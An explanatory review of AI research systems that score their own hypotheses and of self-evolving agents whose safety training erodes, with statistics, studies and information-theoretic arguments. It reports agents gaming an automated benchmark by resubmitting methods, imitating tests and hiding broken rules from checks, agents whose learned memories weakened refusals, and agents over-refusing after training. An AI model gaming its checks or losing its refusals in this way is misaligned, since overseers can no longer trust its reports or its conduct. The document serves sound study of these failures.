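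## Research systems that rank their own hypotheses

A Python interpreter can check a solution to a programming puzzle in a fraction of a second, but an open research question has no known answer to check against. Several AI systems now work on such questions by repeating a cycle of four steps.

1. **Propose.** A language model reads published work and writes hypotheses, often dozens for one question.
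2. **Test.** The system runs an experiment, or people run one for it.
3. **Score.** A judge rates the hypotheses, or the papers written about them.
4. **Choose.** The system develops the candidates with the highest scores and drops the rest.

Only testing a hypothesis gives the system direct evidence from the world. The model can also draw on published papers when it proposes hypotheses, but they report the answers to earlier questions. A judge can use the test result if it scores a hypothesis afterward, but laboratory work is slow and expensive, so many systems score first and test only a few candidates. The judge in those systems has to guess the results.

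These systems often leave the model's parameters unchanged and store their progress in notes, archives and rankings. An overrated hypothesis then does harm by becoming the starting point for later ones. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and identifies the judge as the common bottleneck. It ranks judges from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of itself at the bottom, and reports that systems with higher-ranked judges have demonstrated stronger improvements.

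### The best of a hundred guesses

Suppose a system writes 100 equally good hypotheses, and its judge scores each with some random error. Even if the judge is unbiased, the top score will average about 2.5 standard deviations above the rest, because it belongs to the hypothesis whose error raised its score the most. A similar effect leads policies in learned simulators to choose unfamiliar actions.

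Real hypotheses differ in quality, and a score usually carries some information about it. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between score and true quality. If both follow bell curves, the top-scoring candidate has an expected true quality of

ρ × (expected top score),

with each quantity measured in its own standard deviations above the average.

| Candidates | Expected top score | Expected true quality if ρ = 0.3 | Gap |
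|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.46 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.75 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.97 | 2.27 |

Writing more hypotheses improves the choice, but the score rises more than three times as fast as the quality. The formula also assumes the correlation holds among the most extreme candidates. If the system learns what the judge overrates, the real gain could be smaller, or even negative.

If the system uses its scores to shortlist ten of the 100 hypotheses, tests all ten accurately and keeps the best, the expected quality of its choice rises from 0.75 to about 2.0. Testing ten hypotheses picked at random would give about 1.5, so most of the gain comes from the tests, though the weak scores are still useful for deciding what to test.

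### Ideas before and after someone tries them

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how well ratings of an idea predict the rating of the finished work. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models, and experts had already scored them as written proposals. Each of 43 researchers received a random idea from the topics they preferred, without being told whether a person or an AI agent had written it. They spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. Other experts reviewed the papers, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

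| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas initially scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures but ended up scoring lower. Their scores also fell more than those of the human ideas, a difference that is statistically significant on every measure. The final gap is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, so the study doesn't establish that human ideas lead to better papers.

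Reviewers of the proposals had often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the papers could see the results. The second group also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs that the first had mostly overlooked. Some AI proposals were hard to carry out. Six included ratings by human evaluators, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money, and another named a dataset that doesn't exist. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the main finding.

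The correlation between overall scores before and after testing was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For the excitement scores of AI ideas, it was −0.32. With only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, none of these figures is reliably different from zero, and disagreement among reviewers would make any real correlation look weaker. Still, the correlation of 0.3 in the selection example looks optimistic for ideas like these. The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and a newer one might propose more practical experiments. But independent experts scored the proposals, and they too had to guess how the tests would turn out, so the problem isn't confined to models that judge themselves.

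### The AI Scientist and its automated reviewer

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, built a system called The AI Scientist to carry out the whole research cycle in machine learning, where experiments can run entirely on a computer. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which builds an archive of ideas and discards any too close to published work. It then writes code and runs experiments, using the best result from each stage to start the next. Finally, it writes a paper, which an Automated Reviewer scores. The reviewer is a language model that writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

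The numbers in these papers come from executed code, but the code may not test the idea correctly. Lu and colleagues list incorrect implementations among the system's common failures, along with underdeveloped ideas and inaccurate citations.

They validated the reviewer against real decisions from ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. The table uses papers from 2025, which the reviewer's model could not have seen in training. The human figures come from an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in which separate groups reviewed the same papers.

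| | Automated Reviewer | Human reviewers | Random decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 66% | 52% |
| Share of rejected papers it would accept | 52% | 17% | 50% |
| Share of accepted papers it would reject | 17% | 52% | 48% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on accepted papers and the accuracy on rejected ones, so a reviewer that accepts too many papers can score the same as one that rejects too many. The Automated Reviewer is good at recognising papers that the conference accepted, but it also accepts about half of those the conference rejected.

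Accepting weak papers is a worse fault than rejecting good ones when most of a system's papers are weak. If 10 of every 100 papers deserved acceptance, the Automated Reviewer would accept about eight of them and 47 of the other 90, so only 15% of the papers it accepted would deserve it. With human reviewers' error rates, about 24% would.

The conference's decisions are also an unreliable standard. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. People wrote most or all of the papers in the validation set, so it is weak evidence of how well the reviewer judges the machine-written papers it was built for. Lu and colleagues found that the reviewer's scores rose steadily when newer language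 models ran The AI Scientist, which they take as a sign that the research is improving. More polished writing could explain part of the rise.

The system's strongest outside test was peer review at an ICLR workshop. Lu and colleagues submitted three of its papers with the organisers' consent, and the reviewers knew that some submissions were machine-made but not which. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6.33 and would probably have been accepted if the team had not withdrawn it as planned. The other two fell short of acceptance. The workshop accepted 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

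People had also filtered the system's output at each stage, checking that the ideas suited the workshop and that the code ran correctly. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, a 2025 assessment, notes that the system's most enthusiastic commentators had never tried it, and puts the price of the first version at about $15 per paper. At that price, a developer could generate hundreds of papers and submit only the most promising. Lu and colleagues disclosed all three submissions, but as Kirgis and colleagues point out, nothing obliges other developers to report their failures.

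### A tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses before anyone tests them. A scientist describes a research goal, and a group of agents built on Gemini models proposes hypotheses, criticises them and enters them in a tournament. The tournament ranks them by Elo rating, a system best known from chess (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). The winner of each match takes points from the loser, and takes more if the winner had the lower rating. On the usual scale, a player who is 400 points ahead is expected to win about 91% of the time.

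Each match between two hypotheses is a simulated scientific debate, and a Gemini agent picks the winner. One agent then rewrites the leading hypotheses, and another looks for patterns in the debates and passes advice to the other agents.

Across 203 research goals, the ratings of Co-Scientist's best hypotheses kept rising as it spent more computing time, with no sign of levelling off. Gottweis and colleagues point out that the system does not optimise the rating directly. But its agents learn which arguments win debates, so later hypotheses could become more persuasive without becoming more likely to be true. The paper acknowledges that the ratings do not rest on independent ground truth. Using the same ratings, Co-Scientist also ranked its own hypotheses above those of rival models and above the "best guess" answers of the biomedical experts who had set 15 of the goals.

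A tournament can reduce some kinds of favouritism. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) describes one for economics papers in which the judge comes from a different developer, to keep it from favouring its own style. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the match is a draw if the verdicts differ. The judge still can't determine from reading a paper whether its finding would hold up.

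Gottweis and colleagues also asked the experts to rank the outputs of four systems on 11 of the goals, without telling them which system had produced each output. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best. Random ranking would give an average of 2.5, and with 11 goals a difference this small could easily be chance. The experts' preferences therefore only weakly support the tournament.

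The laboratory results are better evidence that the system is useful. Oncologists chose five existing drugs from the system's 30 top-ranked candidates for treating acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and three of them inhibited leukaemia cells. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial on patients with advanced disease. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier evidence of working against this cancer. Experts selected three, and one of them, KIRA6, was active. It inhibited one type of leukaemia cell at an eighteenth of the dose needed for the non-leukaemia control cells, but two of the other three leukaemia cell types needed a higher dose than the control cells did.

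In a separate project on liver scarring, drugs aimed at two of the three targets Co-Scientist proposed worked in miniature livers grown from human cells. Co-Scientist's top-ranked explanation of how certain genetic elements spread between bacteria also matched a mechanism that a research group had found but not yet published. The match is impressive, although people who already knew the answer had chosen the question.

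These tests show that some of the hypotheses were right, but not that a higher rating made a hypothesis more likely to be right, because the drugs and targets all ranked high and an expert had then selected them. Testing some low-ranked candidates alongside them would measure what the tournament adds.

### Two papers that their own reviewers would not pass

Kirgis and colleagues gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors. An author from each original paper, who knew the research question unusually well, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

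Both authors rejected the work, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments, and the authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable. But the agents dropped those hypotheses after small tests on handpicked or artificial data. The agent in the persona study had planned up to 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

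Small tests can produce both false positives and false negatives. If a sound idea has a 30% chance of showing an effect in a small test, a system that drops every idea after one failure will lose 70% of its sound ideas. The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so they dropped those first.

This failure doesn't fit the argument against self-judging loops well, because the agents' own reviews were negative. Over about 15 rounds, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. In the tabular-data study, it warned that the failure of six hand-designed measures did not prove that no measure could work, and the human reviewer called the same inference "a huge leap". The agent responded to such criticism by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, but it needed a new approach.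 Both agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside AI reviewing tools they consulted.

The self-reviews were milder than the experts' and usually gave a "weak reject". Kirgis and colleagues think a reviewer like this might be good enough to train a better researcher, but they can't tell, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

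The evidence comes from two questions. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the same question in a different way. The team also discloses that some of its core members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had most of the same problems, so the problems are probably not specific to one model or its software.

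### Fixed tests as the judge

Automated research has done better where a fixed test can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes). For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods. Each method trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks.

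The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model whose score rises from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Closing 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would give an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero. The evaluation also disqualified methods that damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

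The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success). For most behaviours, these figures are the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores, so they are probably too high, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner say of their comparison with human researchers. They therefore tested the top-scoring method for each behaviour on another benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the trained model did better than the original in all ten cases. They then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and tested their choices with simulated conversations that they hadn't used in the selection. The trained models behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison.

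Choosing a method on one set of data and reporting its success on another directly addresses the selection problem. But the benchmarks are still an incomplete measure of good behaviour, and the methods could have harmed abilities that nobody tested. The range of benchmarks also mattered, because methods that the agents developed against only one benchmark did not generalise.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven behaviours the researchers had made proposals for. The researchers had up to eight hours for each idea but could not see results and revise, while the agents could try again after every score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner don't treat this as a direct comparison.

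Of the 1,601 methods, the team excluded 39, or 2.4%, for cheating. In about two-thirds of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. This is the selection problem with a single candidate, since the best of ten attempts will average about 1.5 standard deviations of scoring error above the method's true score. Other cases involved training data that imitated the tests, or attempts to hide a broken rule from the automated checks. Only one excluded method had reached the top three for its behaviour, and none was the method that the team reported. The 2.4% covers only cheating that the monitoring detected, and Opus 4.8, the model behind the agents, made the final decision on each suspected case. The unseen benchmark gives some protection against cheating that the monitor missed, because a lucky score on one set of tests won't usually carry over to another.

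In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best data had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the fully trained Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The simulated conversations supplied both the score the agent was trying to raise and the reported result, so this finding is less protected against selection than those for small models.

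### Mathematics manuscripts and a self-rated index

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, the language AlphaProof uses, so a mathematician mainly has to check what the formal statement means and whether the result matters. The manuscripts without Lean proofs need an expert to follow the whole argument. OpenAI warns that they could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026).

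The same model wrote both groups, so it is the checker that gives a reader much better grounds for believing the first, however skilled the model is. A fluent but invalid proof looks much like a valid one, and publishing hundreds at once makes it harder for experts to read them all. If experts choose which proofs to read by how convincing they look, they face the selection problem too.

Companies also use models to judge how much research their models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Even if every rating were accurate, the figure would show who directed the work, not whether the research was right. People outside the company could rate a sample of the same projects to show how much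 the 26% depends on the judge.

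## What happens to safety training when agents learn only from themselves

Running a program can reveal a wrong calculation, and an experiment can refute a hypothesis, but neither can settle whether an agent should have refused a request. Developers teach language models when to refuse through safety training, usually a late stage of training that makes them more likely to refuse harmful requests. If a model later judges its own conduct, it applies the standards in its current parameters and notes. If those standards have shifted, the model can approve conduct it would originally have rejected, and the loop keeps no copy of the earlier standards for comparison.

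A decline in safety doesn't prove that this has happened, because training on unrelated tasks can make a model forget its safety training, and text in a model's prompt can change its behaviour without changing its parameters. Researchers usually measure the decline by giving an agent the same harmful requests before and after it learns and having another model grade the responses. The grader makes mistakes, but it stays outside the loop and doesn't change.

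### An isolated society of agents

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran two small systems of agents for 20 rounds without outside correction. One was a proposer–solver system trained by reinforcement learning. In the other, an agent discussed a topic with all the others each round, and a summary went into memory. All the agents used Qwen3-8B, an Alibaba model with 8 billion parameters.

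The researchers tested the agents from every round with 50 harmful requests, using an automated attack that searches for wording that gets a model to comply. They scored the responses for harm from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). In the reinforcement learning system, the average score rose from 3.6 to 4.1, and more attacks succeeded. Its accuracy also fell on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The memory system lost its resistance to attack more slowly, but its truthfulness declined faster, perhaps because the summaries passed on factual mistakes.

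A rise of 0.5 is an eighth of the scale, and the agents' answers under attack were already quite harmful at the start. The paper compares the systems only with themselves in earlier rounds, not with matching systems that received outside correction, so the decline can't be attributed to isolation. In the reinforcement learning system, the feedback was on answers to questions and no part of the loop evaluated conduct, so ordinary forgetting could explain that system's decline.

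Wang and colleagues claim in their abstract that a society of agents cannot keep evolving, stay isolated and remain safe all at once. They argue in part that a round's samples can lack refusals of rare requests, just as rare kinds of document disappear in model collapse, and that training then does nothing to maintain those refusals. They assume that a behaviour becomes less likely whenever a round contains nothing similar to it, and conclude that isolated systems "typically" become less safe, which is a weaker claim than impossibility. The assumption may also be wrong, because a neural network may keep refusing kinds of request that were missing from its latest training data.

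The researchers also collected examples from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, including a mock religion called Crustafarianism and a thread about destroying human civilisation to which several agents added details. They selected these posts and gave no counts or comparison, and agents can play along with one another in conversation without any change in their training. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as showing that isolated agents gradually lose their safety alignment, but the two papers share several authors, so the citation adds no independent support.

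### Lessons that weaken refusals

Some of the largest declines in safety came from agents whose parameters never changed. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, let a coding agent work on ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down strategies from its attempts. They then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 159 when it didn't have the strategies and 87 when it did.

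In another experiment, an automated search spent 20 iterations redesigning the steps a different model followed to solve programming problems. The table shows how each system handled the malicious requests, including after the researchers added a short instruction to its prompt. They instructed the coding agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide independently, and the redesigned system to pay attention to safety when combining answers.

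| | Before | After | After the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with strategies: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Agent with strategies: harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Redesigned steps: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Redesigned steps: harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The coding agent had not lost its safety training, since deleting the strategies would restore the original agent. Testing it with the same amount of unrelated text instead would show whether the strategies themselves weakened its refusals or whether any long insertion would have.

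The redesigned system made three attempts at each task and combined them. Shao and colleagues found that the combining step could favour a more detailed, more harmful answer. If that step always chose an answer over a refusal, the system would refuse only when all three attempts did. If each attempt independently refused 36.3% of the time, the system would refuse 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, so the match may be partly luck. Still, choosing among several answers can remove most refusals even if the model refuses as often as before on each attempt.

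External feedback can also reinforce unsafe behaviour. In a customer service simulation, an agent's behaviour stayed stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60, its rate of unsafe actions had jumped. The rating was independent of the agent's beliefs, but it measured only the customer's satisfaction, not the company's interests.

Shao and colleagues also wrote misleading memories by hand for 40 cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. With these memories, seven leading models acted against the interests of users or businesses in about 72% of cases on average, compared with none without them. This measures how easily bad memories mislead a model, but not how often agents would write such memories themselves. Agents that created and reused their own software tools did so unsafely in 65.5% of test cases, but the test didn't include an earlier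 version of the agents for comparison, so it can't show that safety declined.

### Forgetting under an exact judge

Self-training that changes a model's parameters also made models less safe. Shao and colleagues tested models trained with Absolute Zero, in which a model sets its own programming tasks and a Python interpreter checks its answers. All of the models did worse on safety tests after training, and in two 200-step runs their scores fell gradually.

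Self-judgement can't explain this result, because Python's standards were fixed and didn't cover the models' conduct. The self-made data also contained nothing explicitly harmful. Most likely, practising on programs weakened the models' tendency to refuse harmful requests, which the practice never exercised. Shao and colleagues cite research suggesting that safety training is superficial and easily eroded.

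However, some of these models were base models, which had received little training in how to respond to requests and may rarely have refused harmful ones to begin with. They may have become better at carrying out all kinds of requests, including harmful ones. Training the same models for as long on programming problems written by people would show whether making their own tasks contributed to the decline. After one model's self-training, a short course of safety training raised its share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before self-training.

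*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a similar decline in agents that learned only from harmless experience. Records of carrying out tasks were a main cause, perhaps because agents tend to repeat the kind of action that fills their records. Adding records of refusals reduced unsafe behaviour but made the agents refuse too often.

Training can also work against safety more directly. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a "safety tax", where safety training lowers reasoning performance. If so, a loop that rewards only performance will favour changes that undo the safety training.

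Unlike the isolated-society study, *SEABench* (2026) compared self-evolving agents with unevolved versions on the same tests, with 3,435 attempts each. The evolved agents completed more tasks in all but one of the combinations tested, but they also had more safety failures, 1,105 (32%) against 833 (24%). In 514 cases only the evolved agent had a safety failure, and in 242 only the unevolved one did, so learning removed some failures but added about twice as many. The tests deliberately put agents under stress, so the percentages would probably be lower in ordinary use.

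Because performance and safety can move in opposite directions, a developer can't rely on performance to decide when to stop training. Wang and colleagues propose stopping a loop when a new round's data adds little to the previous round's. In their experiments, this rule ended training close to peak accuracy, but it doesn't measure how the model responds to harmful requests.

### A judge that grew stricter

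*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) gives the clearest example of a judge's standards drifting. The researchers trained a language model to judge whether responses met a user's requirements, such as being concise or following a requested format. In one version, the judge had to infer the requirements from the conversation, with no correct list to compare against. Each round of training used the judge's outputs from the previous round.

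The judge evaluated the same responses throughout, so any change in its verdicts had to come from the judge itself. It accepted fewer of them in every round and eventually rejected nearly all, although its criticisms looked plausible at each stage.

Small changes can add up in this way even when each round looks reasonable. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of a fixed set of responses, and each new version rejects a fifth of what the previous version accepted. Every version agrees with the one before it on at least 82% of the responses, but after ten rounds the judge accepts only about 10%.

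Li and colleagues describe the experiment in one paragraph, as ongoing work. They don't report acceptance rates, the number of rounds, or results for a judge trained the same way but with written requirements, so we don't know how large the effect is or how much a written list would help. The judge also became stricter, so an agent that judged its own conduct this way might end up refusing harmless requests, the opposite of the decline in the experiments on refusals.

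A separate test measured how consistent a judge was when given written requirements. The judge scored 1,000 responses 16 times each, and for only 24% of them did it give the same verdict on every requirement every time. Its individual verdicts may have been much more consistent than that figure suggests. With five requirements per response, a judge that departed from its usual verdict just 1.8% of the time would also score about 24%. Reinforcement learning with this judge still produced a model that did well on unfamiliar tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the errors being random noise, unlike the bias that a drifting standard introduces.

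### One alarming transcript

Absolute Zero includes a transcript in which a Llama model, while designing a puzzle, wrote that the aim was to outsmart intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. The paper calls this an "uh-oh moment". The transcript warrants further study, but one example can't show that self-training made the model hostile to people.

The model was working as the proposer, which gets more reward for puzzles the solver usually fails, so talk of outsmarting someone fits the task. Python checked the puzzle, and the commentary around it earned no reward. The phrase could also have come from the human writing Llama was first trained on. If such remarks appeared once in 100,000 outputs and never became more common, a million outputs would still contain about ten, enough for a reader looking for examples to find one.

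To show a trend, researchers would need random samples from before training and from several points during it, and a rater outside the loop to count the remarks. Even if the count rose, that would be a change in what the model writes, and they would need to test separately whether its actions changed too.

### Self-criticism against written principles

A model can judge its own conduct by a standard it did not invent. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer using a principle from a written list, revises it, and then trains on the revisions. In a second stage, a model compares pairs of answers using the principles, and its preferences provide the reward for reinforcement learning.

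In Anthropic's tests, people who compared the answers found the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human judgments of harm. Those people were outside the loop, so the result doesn't depend on the model's evaluation of itself. People also supplied the judgments used to train the model to be helpful. Too much training still made some answers overly harsh or full of stock phrases, even though the principles had not changed.

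Li and colleagues place Constitutional AI among the methods that work because they hold their reference fixed. They also cite a newer Anthropic system for building software, in which a separate, unchanging evaluator judged the work and the results were much better than when one agent both built and judged the software. This result supports separating the two roles, but it concerns software quality, and the separation might have helped even if the evaluator had not stayed fixed.

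A written principle stays the same when training changes the model, and people can use it to check individual verdicts, but the text doesn't fix how the model interprets it. A program can enforce "use fewer than 200 words", but applying "avoid helping with serious harm" requires judging what counts as help and how serious the harm is. If the same parameters determine both how the model behaves and how it interprets the principle, training can change both together. Constitutional AI's second stage avoids much of this problem because the model that supplies the preferences doesn't change as the other model is trained. Its success is therefore evidence that a fixed text works with a fixed interpreter, but much weaker evidence that it works in a long loop where each new model interprets the text for itself.

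A judge's explanations may not reveal the standard it uses. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, the correct solutions in a judge's training data came from one family of models and tended to be long, while the incorrect ones came from another and were short. The judge learned to grade solutions by length and style. Its written reasoning still looked like a careful check of the mathematics. The problem became visible only because the judge's accuracy on balanced examples stopped improving while its reward kept rising. A model could likewise cite a safety principle in every critique but base its verdicts on something else.

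Schaul's feedback condition requires a judge to keep agreeing with the outside observer as the agent changes, and a fixed text can't guarantee that. Developers can test whether the judge has changed by keeping a set of responses out of training and having every new version of the judge score them. If the verdicts change, so has the judge, as it did in Li and colleagues' experiment. To learn whether the new verdicts are better or worse, developers also need people to judge the same responses.

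## What information theory proves about closed loops, and what it leaves open

If a system simulates coin tosses from its own belief about the coin, no number of simulated tosses will show that the belief is wrong. Information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, extends this result to any closed loop without an outside check. The proof is short but easy to overinterpret.

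### The data-processing bound

Mutual information, written I(X; P), is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing P reduces uncertainty about X. Here X is a fact about the world and P is the full set of a model's parameters. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A model whose stored answer to such a question is right 90% of the time has 0.53 bits of information about it, and a model whose stored answer is right only half the time has none.

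Suppose the model P generates data Q and trains on it, becoming a new model P′. If nothing else enters the loop, P′ depends only on P and on random choices unrelated to X. Someone who already knows P therefore learns nothing more about X from P′. In symbols, I(X; P′ | P) = 0, where the bar means "given that P is known".

The information that P and P′ jointly contain about X is the same whichever of them comes first in the count:

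I(X; P) + I(X; P′ | P) = I(X; P′) + I(X; P | P′).

The second term on the left is zero, and the last term on the right can't be negative, so

I(X; P′) ≤ I(X; P).

This is the data-processing inequality. As Li and colleagues point out, it applies to every round, so the model's information about X can never rise. For example, if the new model copies the stored answer wrongly 10% of the time, its answer is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and its information drops from 0.53 bits to 0.32.

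Li and colleagues also predict that a closed loop will collapse. The inequality alone doesn't support this, because it allows the information to stay the same forever. The losses come from limited samples and imperfect training, which vary from loop to loop. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) shows that a model trained perfectly to imitate its predecessor reproduces it, so in an ideal closed loop the model never changes.

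The bound doesn't limit accuracy either. A model that gets a yes-or-no question wrong every time has a full bit of information about it, because anyone who reversed its answers would always be right. Majority-vote training can raise accuracy without adding information, because the parameters before training already determine which answer is most common.

### Information that enters unnoticed

The proof assumes that nothing except P carries information about X into the new model. If an outside signal S also affects training, the same reasoning gives

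I(X; P′) ≤ I(X; P) + I(X; S | P).

The extra term is the information S provides about X beyond what the model already contains. A judge that retrains on the model's own outputs adds no such information, because its verdicts then depend only on P and chance. Random sampling adds none either, but Li and colleagues note that it produces varied outputs for an outside signal to choose from.

Developers often let outside information into a closed loop without counting it. Someone who saves 1,000 versions of a model and uses an answer key to pick the best lets in at most about 10 bits, because log₂ 1,000 is roughly 10. Even this little information can matter a great deal. Shafayat and colleagues used about 170 true answers only to decide when to stop majority-vote training, which let them stop before accuracy collapsed.

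### Why self-play doesn't break the bound

KataGo became stronger than any human professional by practising on games it had generated. The rules of Go already determine the best move in every position, even though nobody could ever finish the calculation. Given the rules, there is no uncertainty about that move, so self-play had no missing information to supply. The mutual information between the move and the generated games is therefore zero, and the bound holds trivially.

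Mutual information doesn't account for the computation needed to work something out from data. By this measure, someone who reads the number 8,051 already has complete information about its factors, 83 and 97, even though a real learner would still have to calculate them.

Zenil and colleagues illustrate the difference with a row of digits that are all 0 except for a single 1. A row of 1,024 digits contains 10 bits of information about where the 1 is. A learner that has time to read only half the row gets 5.5 bits on average. Half the time it finds the 1 and gets all 10 bits, and otherwise it gets 1 bit, because it has ruled out half the positions. Reading further gives the learner more information, although the row hasn't changed.

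In a related experiment, the researchers gave several prediction methods the first 16 digits of a sequence of 0s and 1s. Some methods searched for rules that could have produced those digits, and the researchers gradually let them consider longer rules. The extra searching improved predictions without any new data. The most accurate method eventually predicted 75% of the next 64 digits correctly, compared with 54% for a small transformer trained on the same 16 digits. But the comparison with the transformer is uneven, because the search methods chose from a list of 11,250 rules that included the right one.

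### What a limited learner can learn

Liu, Qi and colleagues use a measure of information that depends on what the learner can store and compute. Imagine sending some data to another person by first sending a model of it, then correcting whatever the model fails to predict. The total length of the message is

length of the model + length of the corrections.

Among the models the learner has enough memory and time to use, one gives the shortest message. The length of that model is the data's learnable information, or epiplexity. The corrections are the part that looks like noise to this learner. The table gives rough, invented figures for 1,000-bit messages.

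| Data | Length of the model, in bits | Length of the corrections, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 01 repeated 500 times | 20 | 0 |
| Tosses of a fair coin | 0 | 1,000 |
| Output of a complicated rule, with some noise | 200 | 300 |
| The same output, for a learner that can't run the rule | 0 | 1,000 |

A self-training loop needs data like the third row, with structure that the model hasn't learned yet but can. Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a loop can make progress without new outside information by turning what looked like noise into structure the model can use. A model of fixed size can learn only so much structure, so they propose giving it more parameters or more computing time as the loop continues, along with new outside sources.

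Information can be learnable without being true. If a model wrote thousands of sums with the same mistake in carrying digits, its data would have about as much learnable structure as correct sums. A loop could therefore increase the amount of learnable information in its data every round while training the model to do arithmetic incorrectly.

The stopping rule that Wang, Li and colleagues proposed depends on a test of whether a loop is still producing anything new. After each round, they fit a small language model to the round's questions and answers, then measure how much worse it predicts the next round's text. If the fit is perfect, the difference equals

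KL divergence + change in entropy,

where KL divergence measures how far the new text's distribution is from the old one, and entropy measures how unpredictable each round's text is.

They tracked this quantity through 15 rounds of R-Zero, in which a model's majority vote supplies the answers to its own questions. The quantity reached zero in round 3, while accuracy peaked in round 4 and began its main decline in round 9. Four better-known indicators, including the variety of the wording and the spread of the rewards, fluctuated without giving a clear warning. Wang, Li and colleagues report the same pattern in five other methods.

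The formula also shows what the test misses. Random strings are hard to predict, so a round of nonsense would score highly. A round with useful new material could score zero if its text also became less varied. The test can suggest when a loop has run out of new text, but determining whether the text was correct requires a separate check.

### When checking is easier than answering

A model often recognises a good answer more reliably than it produces one, a difference researchers call the generation–verification gap. The model can exploit this gap by writing many answers, discarding those it judges wrong and training on the rest. This adds no information to the parameters, but it lets the model write answers using knowledge that it could previously use only to judge them.

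Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time. As a judge, it accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it keeps 30 right ones and 21 wrong ones, so 59% of the kept answers are right. If training makes the model reproduce those answers in the same proportions, its accuracy rises from 30% to 59%. The effect of further rounds depends on how the judge makes its mistakes.

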